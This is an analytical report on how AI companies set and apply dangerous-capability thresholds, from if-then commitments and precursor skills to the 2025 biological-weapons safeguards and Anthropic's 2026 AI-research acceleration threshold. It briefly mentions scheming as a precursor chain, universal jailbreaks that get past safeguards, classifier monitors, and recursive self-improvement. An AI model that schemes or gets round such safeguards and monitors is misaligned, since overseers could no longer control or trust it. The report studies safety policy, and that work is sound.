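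Karnofsky himself listed limits of if-then commitments. He expected that many current tests could look ill-conceived within a year or two, and warned against assuming that the commitments would be ready if very dangerous abilities arrived in the next few years. He doubted that anyone could ever fully rule out a dangerous ability. He did not think the approach suited harms that build up through many small incidents, and he accepted that the most important danger might be one nobody had listed. Some safeguards would help even then, such as preventing the theft of a model, which protects against many kinds of misuse.

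Karnofsky didn't expect voluntary promises to hold companies back from large profits, so he thought regulation would eventually be necessary, and probably international coordination too. Until then, a careful company could lose ground to a careless one, so he suggested that early commitments could include an escape clause. The clause would let a company stop complying if a rival that wasn't complying came close to building a more capable model. This is reasonable for one company on its own, but if every company adopts such a clause, a single careless rival can release them all from their commitments.

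### Precursors

Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models, proposes that companies break each dangerous ability down into the smaller skills that a model needs first, so that they don't have to wait for the ability itself. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) describes these as "but for" skills, because the dangerous act would be impossible without them. Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, arrange these skills in zones that lead up to a "red line", a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards.

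One proposal uses the example of scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues aims that its developers didn't intend. It lays out a series of skills, each necessary for the next, that ends in scheming. The proposal presents this series as an illustration, not a complete list, so little in it can be checked against later events.

A company would tell a government AI safety institute about each precursor as soon as it found one in its own tests. The institute would guard the information more closely as the model approached the red line, and would alert its counterparts abroad. At the time, outsiders often learned about a model's abilities only on release or later. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 but did not publish its system card until that August.

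Calling a skill a precursor is a stronger claim than drawing an arrow on Cremer and Whittlestone's map, because it means the skill is necessary for the dangerous capability. If that is right, a model without the skill can't have the capability, so precursors are very useful for ruling it out. Finding a precursor is much weaker evidence of danger, since the model may lack everything else it needs.

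People can be wrong about what a capability requires, as Hofstadter was about chess. A safety institute that was waiting for general intelligence as the precursor to champion chess would have had no warning of Deep Blue. A mistaken precursor can make a dangerous model look safe, as well as wasting attention, which is the main harm from a mistaken canary.

Pistillo (2025) proposes in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* that standards bodies agree on one list of precursors, which all companies would use as triggers. Shared and more specific triggers would be easier for outsiders to check than phrases like "meaningfully improved assistance". A company that found a precursor would have to contain the risk unless it could present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a particular setting.

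Pistillo considers three main objections. Experts may never agree on the precursors. An international standard usually takes about three years, by which time the list could be out of date. It might also be easier just to define "meaningfully improved assistance" properly. Pistillo replies that experts can begin with the parts they agree on, and that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could move faster than a standards organisation. The objection about speed looks stronger now, because a three-year process that began when Pistillo wrote, in January 2025, would still have been running when OpenAI declared Astra to be over its Critical threshold twenty months later.

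### Risk instead of capability

All of these methods choose an ability and assume that it indicates danger. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) considers the more direct approach of setting a risk threshold, which is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a threshold could require that a model not raise the yearly chance of a cyberattack of a certain size by more than a certain amount.

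Other industries have worked this way for decades. American aviation guidance sets a limit of one in a billion per flight hour on the probability of a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely. British nuclear regulators consider a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

Risk thresholds have several advantages. They concern the harm itself, so they can't be set on an ability that turns out to be harmless. They measure the risks from hacking and biological weapons in the same units, such as expected deaths, so a company can spend its safety budget where it does the most good. And a company that has committed to a number can't decide later that whatever risk it finds is acceptable.

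A risk estimate can still come out low, though, and nobody can estimate these risks well. There are few past incidents to learn from, and neither companies nor governments have all the relevant information. Companies know what their models can do, while governments know more about who might misuse them. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, which companies would then use for most decisions. An analyst decides how much risk is acceptable, traces the ways a model could contribute to harm, and then works out which level of capability would push the risk over the limit.

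A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose society will accept at most an extra 0.1% chance per year of a particular kind of biological attack. The extra risk is roughly

serious attempts per year × increase in each attempt's chance of success.

If people with access to the model make 0.2 serious attempts per year, or one every five years, the model may raise the chance of success by at most 0.001 / 0.2, or half a percentage point. If they make only 0.02 attempts per year, the limit is five percentage points. So if estimates of the number of attempts differ by a factor of ten, the capability threshold does too.

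The stricter limit would also be very hard to test. By the usual statistical standards, an experiment would need nearly 8,000 people in each group to detect a rise in novices' success rate from 1% to 1.5%.

Capability is easier to use because testers can examine a model without knowing how many terrorists there are or how well hospitals are prepared. But leaving out such facts also makes capability less directly relevant to risk. If suppliers of synthetic DNA started screening every order, the risk from a given model might fall sharply while its score on a virology test stayed the same.

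Risk estimates also depend on the baseline. If a company counts only the risk its model adds to the risk rivals' models already pose, the estimate may be close to zero. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies include in the baseline even the models they expect rivals to release, each could justify recklessness by pointing to the others. Capability thresholds avoid this problem only if they are worded without comparisons to other models.

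Copying a limit from another industry wouldn't settle how much risk is acceptable, because existing limits vary widely. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the limits Koessler and colleagues cite range from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year. They think regulators should ultimately set the limit for AI, because companies lack the legitimacy to decide for everyone. Aviation and nuclear power have long used risk thresholds, but with far better data about failures than anyone has for AI.

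### Early signs or late ones?

Applied to hacking, the four approaches might yield signs like these. The tripwire is Karnofsky's, and the other examples are invented:

| Approach | Possible sign | What might follow |
|---|---|---|
| Canary | A model can remember and reuse what it learned in earlier tasks | Researchers and officials watch the area more closely |
| Precursor | A model can find a familiar type of flaw in unfamiliar code | The company tells a safety institute |
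| Tripwire | A model greatly speeds up the discovery of valuable unknown flaws | The company needs strong safeguards, or must delay |
| Risk threshold | A model adds more than 1% to the yearly chance of a $10 billion attack | The company reduces the risk or notifies a regulator |

Earlier warning signs leave more time to prepare but are more often false alarms. Suppose that safeguards take twelve months to build. An early sign appears well over a year before the danger, but the danger follows in only three cases out of ten. A late sign is always right but appears only two months before the danger, so the company must either halt or go without protection for ten months. Over ten cases, acting on the early sign means building ten sets of safeguards. Waiting for the late sign means building three sets and going through three ten-month gaps. Acting early is better if a gap is more than about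 2.3 times as bad as building a set of safeguards.

A gap without protection against biological weapons or attacks on power plants could easily lead to that much damage. The comparison is less clear if the company is willing to halt, because then the company loses sales during the gap and the public misses whatever good the model would have done. Acting early could also make people stop taking the signs seriously after seven false alarms, which the sum leaves out.

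A company can choose more than one sign. Cremer and Whittlestone prefer false alarms to missed warnings and would set a low bar for canaries, which makes sense when a canary only prompts closer monitoring. Karnofsky sets a high bar because his tripwires can delay a product. The two positions are compatible if a company takes minor measures after early signs and saves drastic ones for later signs. For instance, an early sign could require the company to hire security staff and run harder tests, while only a tripwire would require it to stop. Koessler and colleagues describe a similar arrangement, in which crossing a lower threshold might mean notifying the board or a regulator.

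Karnofsky also suggests leaving a buffer, so that the safeguards become compulsory when tests show a model is getting close to the tripwire. The buffer's size should depend on how fast models improve and how long the safeguards take to build. If one new model can go from well below the buffer to beyond the tripwire, even a company that follows the plan exactly will get its first warning from a model that is already dangerous.

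## What happened when the biological weapons thresholds came due?

Between May and August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released a model with new safeguards against biological weapons. Each company acted because it could no longer be confident that its model was safe without them, although none had established that the safeguards were needed.

They were applying similar thresholds, which they set out in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025):

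| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the help does | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3 | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | "Significantly" helps them to make or obtain, and then use, a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon | Tools available in 2023 |
| OpenAI's "High" | "Novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | "Meaningful" assistance that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat | Tools available in 2021 |
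| Google DeepMind's CBRN Uplift Level 1 | A "low-resourced actor" | "Significantly" assists with scientific protocols and substantially raises the ability to cause mass casualties | Not using generative AI |

The comparison in the last column is a sensible precaution. Because each company compares its model with a world without recent AI, it can't excuse a dangerous model by pointing out that a rival's is just as helpful. But nobody put a number on "significantly" or "meaningful", whereas Karnofsky had specified a 10% chance of success.

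### Claude Opus 4

An AI Safety Level, or ASL, is a set of safeguards. Every Anthropic model before Claude Opus 4 had the baseline set, ASL-2. Under its policy at the time, Anthropic had to move to ASL-3 if a model reached the threshold, or if Anthropic had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold.

The tests of Opus 4 gave mixed results:

| Test | Line set beforehand | Result |
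|---|---|---|
| Volunteers draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, with or without the model | Up to 2.8 times the control group's score is acceptable; 5 times is a significant added risk | 2.53 times |
| The model attempts two long virology tasks | Below 50% rules the ability out; above 80% counts as positive evidence of it | 83% and 72% |
| Virology questions with images | The experts' average, 22.1% | Above it, as the previous model had been |
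| 33 questions about biological weapons | At least as good as experts on 27 | Better than experts on 17 |
| Four sets of questions on laboratory biology | Human level on all four | Human level on three |

The planning trial was too small to show clearly whether Opus 4 had crossed the thresholds. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan. The control group, which had only the internet, scored 25% on average, give or take 13 points, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%, give or take 13. The ratio was 2.53, but it would be 1.7 if the control group's true average were at the top of its margin and 5.3 if it were at the bottom. Since the control group scored 25%, even perfect plans would have scored only four times as much, so the fivefold threshold could not be met. That left only Anthropic's alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8.

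Every participant in the trial made critical errors, and the result, 2.53, was within the acceptable limit. But Anthropic judged it too close to that limit to rule the ability out. Outside specialists who questioned the model for three days had also reported substantially more risk in parts of the process, along with mistakes that would have stopped many attackers.

So Anthropic overrode one of its own cut-offs to be more cautious. It used the same discretion to reach the opposite result for Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model released alongside Opus 4. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and about 64% on the virology tasks, above the 50% cut-off for ruling the ability out, but Anthropic kept it at ASL-2. The other evidence was more reassuring, since volunteers with Sonnet 4 scored only 1.7 times as high as the control group. Both decisions are defensible, but an outsider who knew only the cut-offs would have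 struggled to predict them.

The 83% is also less alarming than it looks, because it is the best of five attempts. On a separate test of creative biology, Opus 4 averaged 45% but scored 81% when Anthropic counted the best of 30 attempts. Anthropic preferred the average there, reasoning that an attacker couldn't tell which answers were right. A novice with five answers to a virology question would have much the same trouble picking the right one.

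Anthropic could act quickly because it had begun work on the safeguards when its latest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not yet need them (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). With Opus 4, separate AI programs began to screen conversations as they happened and block help with a narrow class of weapons work. Anthropic also offered rewards to outsiders who found "universal jailbreaks", ways of phrasing requests that reliably get past the safeguards. To prevent theft of the model, it introduced more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must approve access and a limit on how fast data can leave its systems. It said it might remove or adjust the safeguards if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

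### ChatGPT Agent

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. It was the first product OpenAI had classed as "High" for biological risk (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI admitted that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. But it argued that earlier models had already been "on the cusp", and that a series of small improvements could take a model over the threshold even if each looked minor.

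Most of the improvements were small. On 350 virology questions, the model did no better than its predecessors, all of which had beaten the average human score of 40%. On 108 open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols, it did better than any earlier OpenAI model but worse than the median scientist with a PhD. The largest gain came on ten questions that required searching for obscure publications. The model answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5.

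OpenAI also asked seven specialists to spend three to five hours each with a version of the model that rarely refused. They thought it could help considerably, particularly graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience, but that its errors could set a semi-experienced user back by months. Their judgment is hard to apply to a threshold about novices, because the people they thought it could help most were not novices.

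After the classification, OpenAI relied on safeguards to make a release safe, rather than on its models' limitations. It trained the model to refuse, and checked all of its traffic with two automated monitors. A fast one picked out anything to do with biology, and a slower one classified whether the material was dangerous. On deliberately difficult examples, the slower monitor caught about 84% of the dangerous material. OpenAI also banned users who sought help with weapons, and said it might report extreme cases to the police. Before the release, the UK AI Security Institute found seven universal jailbreaks in early versions, which OpenAI then patched.

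In one OpenAI experiment, contractors with scientific training outside biology took quizzes about two biological threats, with and without ChatGPT Agent. On one subject they averaged 50.5% with it and 44.7% without, and on the other 36.9% with it and 37.8% without. The product's safeguards were switched on, so OpenAI rightly presented the experiment as a test of the safeguards. The scores don't show whether the model could help a novice without them, though they are easy to misread as evidence that it couldn't.

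The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, praised the decision. NTI's *Risky Business* lists classifying a model as "High" without definitive evidence among the practices other developers could copy. OpenAI soon made the practice routine, using nearly identical wording for GPT-5 and still treating new models as "High" in biology in August 2026.

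### Google DeepMind's alert level

Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds "critical capability levels" and sets an alert level below each one. According to its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the alert should go off when a model may reach the critical level before the company's next full assessment. Google DeepMind then examines how close the model is and draws up a response, which usually includes safeguards.

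On 1 August 2025, Google DeepMind announced that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert level for CBRN weapons. The model had outscored the best earlier Gemini model on three sets of multiple-choice questions. Specialists who read its longer answers found them often more detailed and sometimes more accurate than before. Google DeepMind described the knowledge in the multiple-choice questions as "necessary, but not sufficient" for causing harm, so the high scores were only weak evidence of danger, though low scores would have been reassuring. The company left open whether the model had reached the critical level, pending "further study". It released the model with extra filters, monitoring and account bans.

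This is the most straightforward of the three cases, because an alert level lets a company act without first deciding whether a model is dangerous. But the alert gave little visible lead time, since the announcement, the extra safeguards and the model all came out together. Google DeepMind also kept the details of its threat models secret to prevent misuse, so outsiders can't judge how large the gap was between the alert level and dangerous capability.

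The current framework also allows Google DeepMind to update the alert level if it decides that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. That is reasonable if the alert was set too low, but it would also be an easy way to explain a warning away. Outsiders would need to see the evidence to know which had happened.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

While the companies were making these decisions, researchers in Massachusetts were directly testing whether AI models help novices do laboratory work of this kind. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had spent at most two weeks on relevant kinds of laboratory work. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five harmless tasks that stand in for steps in making a virus. Three of these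 tasks formed the core sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. They published their main measure beforehand, and the staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each one came from.

The trial used the best models available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in the summer of 2025, with the companies' safety filters off. They included Claude Opus 4, the model whose ability Anthropic had been unable to rule out.

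Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five people without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI either cutting a novice's chances to about a quarter or more than doubling them.

The interval is wide because very few participants finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they estimate the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

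Suppose someone thought, before the trial, that the models were equally likely to make no difference or to double a novice's odds. The trial would miss a real doubling 64% of the time, and if there was no effect, it would correctly find none about 95% of the time. After the null result, the probability of a doubling is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.95), or about 40%, down from 50%. The same calculation for a tripling gives 22%. So the trial is decent evidence against a very large effect, but only weak evidence against a moderate one.

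The secondary results mostly favoured AI:

- The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, though no difference was statistically significant in the full sample.
- The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it (P = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, which was significant.
- The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.
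- When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them.

Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing how few people had finished. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), so it probably did help, but modestly.

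### What the trial says about written tests

Hong and colleagues chose these models partly for their results on the virology questions on which Opus 4 beat the experts. If such scores translated directly into help for novices, the AI group should have done far better than it did.

Novices do gain a lot when the whole task takes place on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, roughly a fourfold increase in the odds of a correct answer, though one set of long virology questions showed no gain. More of the benefit seems to be lost between getting a correct answer on the screen and carrying out a successful experiment.

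Some of the reasons are fairly ordinary. On one laboratory task, the models often recommended the wrong materials, and a novice would have trouble noticing the mistake. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work for a model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a technique is easier to copy from a video than from a description.

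High scores on written tests are therefore weaker evidence of danger than they seemed in 2025. The trial does not weaken the inference that a model with very low scores is unlikely to be much help, but by then the leading models no longer had low scores.

The results do not show that the precautions of 2025 were unnecessary. They appeared nine months after Anthropic had to decide, and they are consistent with AI doubling a novice's chances. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results as an estimate of the worst case. They supplied the laboratory and materials, and did not ask anyone to complete the whole project. Their volunteers had four hours of training in how to use AI, while a determined attacker could practise for months. The models they tested are also well out of date. The upper limit of 2.62 is mildly reassuring because it is just under the 2.8 that Anthropic had called acceptable,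 but Anthropic's figure was for complete weapons projects.

### A threshold that stayed ambiguous

Six days after the trial appeared, Anthropic (2026) admitted that its capability thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Biology was its main example. Its models now passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing those tests was not enough to show that the risk was high. The company had supported a large laboratory trial, probably this one, and found the results ambiguous too. It added that more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends.

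Anthropic had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. But the company found that its own uncertainty left it with a weak case for the rest of the industry to act. This was one of its reasons for rewriting the policy that month.

The current version of the policy, from July 2026, has separate thresholds for known and novel weapons. The lower one, for "non-novel" weapons, is worded much like the 2025 threshold. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated the model as having reached this threshold. The practical effect was limited because Anthropic had already promised to maintain or improve its ASL-3 safeguards.

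The higher threshold concerns new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model reaches it if it can replace the scarce experts whom a team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and members with recent PhDs, and perhaps a few hundred such experts worldwide. This is much more specific than "significantly help", but also harder to test, because there are few experts to compare a model with and a harmless exercise can't show whether a new weapon would work.

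Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released only to approved organisations in November 2026, had not crossed this higher threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the judgment but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. The history of the lower threshold doesn't resolve that doubt, because in that case the models improved gradually and the companies had months of warning.

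Gradual improvement causes a different problem, because a series of small gains can hide the crossing of a threshold. This was one reason Anthropic declined in 2025 to treat its creative biology test as strong evidence that Opus 4 was safe. A company that only checks whether each model is much better than the last may miss slow progress, while one that only checks whether a model has passed a fixed line may not learn of a jump until the model is far beyond it. Google DeepMind's alert levels help with jumps only if, like Karnofsky's buffer, they are set far enough below the dangerous level.

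### Is "we can't rule it out" a sound trigger?

It was a good reason to add safeguards in 2025. Companies that waited for proof would still have had none after the laboratory trial. Anthropic later said that it had put the safeguards in place "at reasonable costs", and the main burden on users was that the filters sometimes blocked legitimate questions. Because the possible harm was mass casualties, even a modest probability of danger justified that inconvenience.

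The trigger becomes less useful once models pass all the quick tests, because it then applies to every new model. The safeguards stay on, which is probably right, but the trigger no longer gives anyone a reason to strengthen them.

It also depends on a company's honesty about its own doubts. Anthropic decided that a ratio of 2.53 was too close to 2.8, and that Sonnet 4's virology scores did not rule out ASL-2. A company that wanted to avoid safeguards could have used the same freedom to declare itself satisfied with both models. It would have had little temptation to do so in 2025, when the response was filters and better security. The temptation is much greater at OpenAI's "Critical" level for biology, where the promised response is to halt development, even though the possible harm there is also greater and doubt therefore deserves at least as much weight.

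## What happened when the threshold for AI speeding up AI research came due?

The biological weapons thresholds concern what a model can help people outside the company do. Anthropic also has a threshold for its models speeding up its own AI research, and on 10 November 2026 it told prospective shareholders that it had met this threshold.

If AI models help build better models, which then help even more, progress could become too fast for safety work, outside testers and governments to keep up. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, AI systems would build their own successors. In the February 2026 edition of its *Risk Report*, Anthropic's working guess was that automated research was the most likely of the threats it tracked to transform the world.

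### The wording

Under version 3.4 of its policy, in force since July 2026, Anthropic considers the threshold met in either of two cases. One is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has four conditions:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" overall AI capabilities to improve at double the usual rate.
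- The rate must be double what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also double the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff, computing power or general productivity.
- If the trend continues, still faster progress must seem likely.

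A doubled rate means as much progress in one year as in two ordinary years. Anthropic's example uses effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If both triple in an ordinary year, effective compute grows 9-fold. Two such years multiply it by 9 × 9, so a doubled rate means 81-fold growth in one year, not 18-fold. Anthropic adds that doubling its researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

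Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy defined the threshold differently. The 2025 policy had two thresholds for AI research. A model reached the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. The higher one was a doubling of the average rate of progress between early 2018 and early 2024. Anthropic put that rate at roughly 35-fold a year, so doubling it meant two years of progress in one, or about 1,000-fold. Version 3.0, in February 2026, had a single threshold, for AI that could "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists a further update to this threshold among the year's policy changes.

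So the test changed from replacing one junior researcher to replacing the entire research staff. According to the current policy, adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible, and the junior-researcher threshold was roughly that.

### February: sixteen members of staff

In its February report, Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as "very low", but it was already running out of tests that could show this. Its best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.613 on a set of tasks modelled on Anthropic's own research. The designer of the tests had judged that a score below 0.6 would rule out equivalence to an entry-level researcher. Anthropic dropped the junior-researcher threshold in the same month that it reported this score. It still judged the model to be short of that level, partly on the basis of a staff survey.

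None of the 16 technical employees surveyed thought it more likely than not that Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better software around it. They said the model couldn't manage a vague task for a week and lacked the organisational knowledge to set priorities. Their estimates of how much it raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

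METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed this part of the report and found the argument inadequate. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarse answer options, and had found in its own earlier research that people answer such questions poorly. Even if the other 15 respondents had been a random sample of staff, up to 18% of staff could still have disagreed, at the usual 95% confidence level. A more basic objection was that Anthropic had argued only against *full* automation, though AI could speed up research substantially well before that.

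METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a field of research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also noted that much of Anthropic's case rested on evidence the public could not see.

Anthropic had also looked for signs that progress was speeding up. In February it estimated, with low confidence, that the pace had been fairly steady for a year. METR later dated the start of the acceleration to October 2025. If METR is right, progress had been speeding up for about four months when Anthropic made its estimate.

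### August: just under two

The August report covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that the public version put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". Anthropic was fairly confident that something other than AI had caused the speed-up in 2025, but thought AI had become a key factor in sustaining the faster pace.

The private version was less reassuring. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR, which read the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators.

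Describing 1.97 as "less than a factor of 2" is literally true but misleading, because nobody can measure the pace of AI research to within 2%. The honest summary was "about two, and we can't tell which side of it we are on". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low.

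Anthropic was further from the threshold on the replacement test. It used a benchmark called CoBench, which measured how often a model could find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff had faced and solved. An unreleased model called "Model 2" scored 62.8%. Anthropic thought a model that could fully replace its researchers would score about 85%. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company was keeping this model for itself.

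Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* quotes Anthropic calling the doubling a "potential early warning". Anthropic is most concerned about a self-reinforcing process that raises effective compute by between 1,000-fold and ten-billion-fold within a year. How early the warning comes depends on the ordinary rate of growth. If effective compute ordinarily grows 9-fold in a year, as in the policy's example, a 1,000-fold increase requires a little over three times the ordinary rate, so a warning at double the rate leaves some room. If it ordinarily grows 35-fold, as Anthropic estimated in 2025, doubling that rate already reaches the bottom of the dangerous range.

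### What METR found

METR had spent 12 August to 29 October examining Anthropic's research, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied benchmark scores, training data and staffing, including figures for unreleased models. They did not ask to try those models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment but did use free access to Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data.

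Most of the team concluded that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though neither 1.3 nor 3 times the old rate would have surprised them. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but they called this very uncertain and thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they also saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

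METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. That is a decent reason, because publishing ways to speed up AI research would bring on the danger the threshold is supposed to warn of, but a company that wanted to avoid scrutiny could give the same reason. METR did not endorse it, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

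### The crossing

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had to file a prospectus that told investors about the risks to its business. Zinner compared three versions of the relevant paragraph:

- On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- On 2 November, it admitted that this had already happened in the past. It added that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
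- On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, on the basis of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. It also removed a sentence stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The model also did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's researchers. As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

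Unusually, Anthropic declared a crossing before it had observed one. None of the biological thresholds allowed for that. Anthropic could do it only because this threshold included the words "or expect", and it did so when most researchers had recently leaned towards thinking that no crossing had been observed. However, it made the announcement in a prospectus, and two days later Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

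Anthropic had mixed incentives for declaring the threshold crossed. A crossing could bring extra duties and bad publicity. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as making recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan, without which Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals. To an investor, "our models are doubling the speed of our research" is partly a warning and partly a selling point. The declaration is therefore weaker evidence of self-restraint than it would be from a company that could only lose by making it.

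### Had progress really doubled?

The day after METR published its findings, Ajeya Cotra concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the project and had not seen the redacted evidence. Whether she is right depends on what one compares the current pace with, how much of the change is due to AI, and how well the available index measures progress.

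METR's main figure comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are. An unusually slow stretch before late 2025 could also exaggerate the speedup. If the recent pace is right, an earlier rate only 26% too low would be enough to raise the ratio from 1.4 to 1.9.

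The policy requires a doubling of the *fastest* extended rate, which guards against a slow baseline. But that rate has to come from a period when AI contributed little to research. Such a period gets harder to find over time, and scores from older, easier benchmarks are a poor guide to how fast progress was then.

**The share due to AI.** "Plausible" is a low standard, and METR's guess of 80% easily meets it. But the share also affects the second condition, which is stricter than it looks. Suppose progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, the rate would be 1.2 times the old one, so the actual rate is only about 1.7 times what Anthropic should expect without AI. Read literally, the condition requires twice that expected rate, or 2.4 times the old one. Cotra's summary of the rule includes only the comparison with the fastest past rate, which makes it easier to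 conclude that the threshold has been crossed.

This calculation is rough because Anthropic's staff had not agreed on a figure for AI's share. But it shows that two people could accept all of METR's numbers and still disagree about the threshold.

An earlier essay, *Over eight months of progress in two*, offers a rival explanation for the jump in scores when Mythos Preview appeared. The model may have been much larger than its predecessors, in which case progress could fall back towards the old trend. METR was able to reject a version of this explanation because it had access to training compute figures, whereas outsiders could only guess at the model's size.

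The index is a composite score meant to indicate the overall rate of progress. The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 covers uncertainty about each model's score, but not about the choice of models or the statistical assumptions. When METR varied its assumption about how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed, its estimate ranged from 1.1 (almost no change in the rate) to 2.9 (nearly triple the rate). Most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

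The index also covers mostly tasks with clear answers, so it leaves out much of what researchers do, such as deciding which experiment is worth running, a problem Messick called construct underrepresentation. Model 2, for example, was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on the index, a lead that Mowshowitz equates with about a month of progress, but it scored 62.8% on CoBench against Mythos 5's 50.3%. He guesses that Anthropic built the model for research without giving it a full range of general skills. If so, an index of general skills will miss some of the progress that matters most for this threshold.

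Better benchmarks may be slow to arrive. Later in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the relevant abilities of public models were also getting harder to measure.

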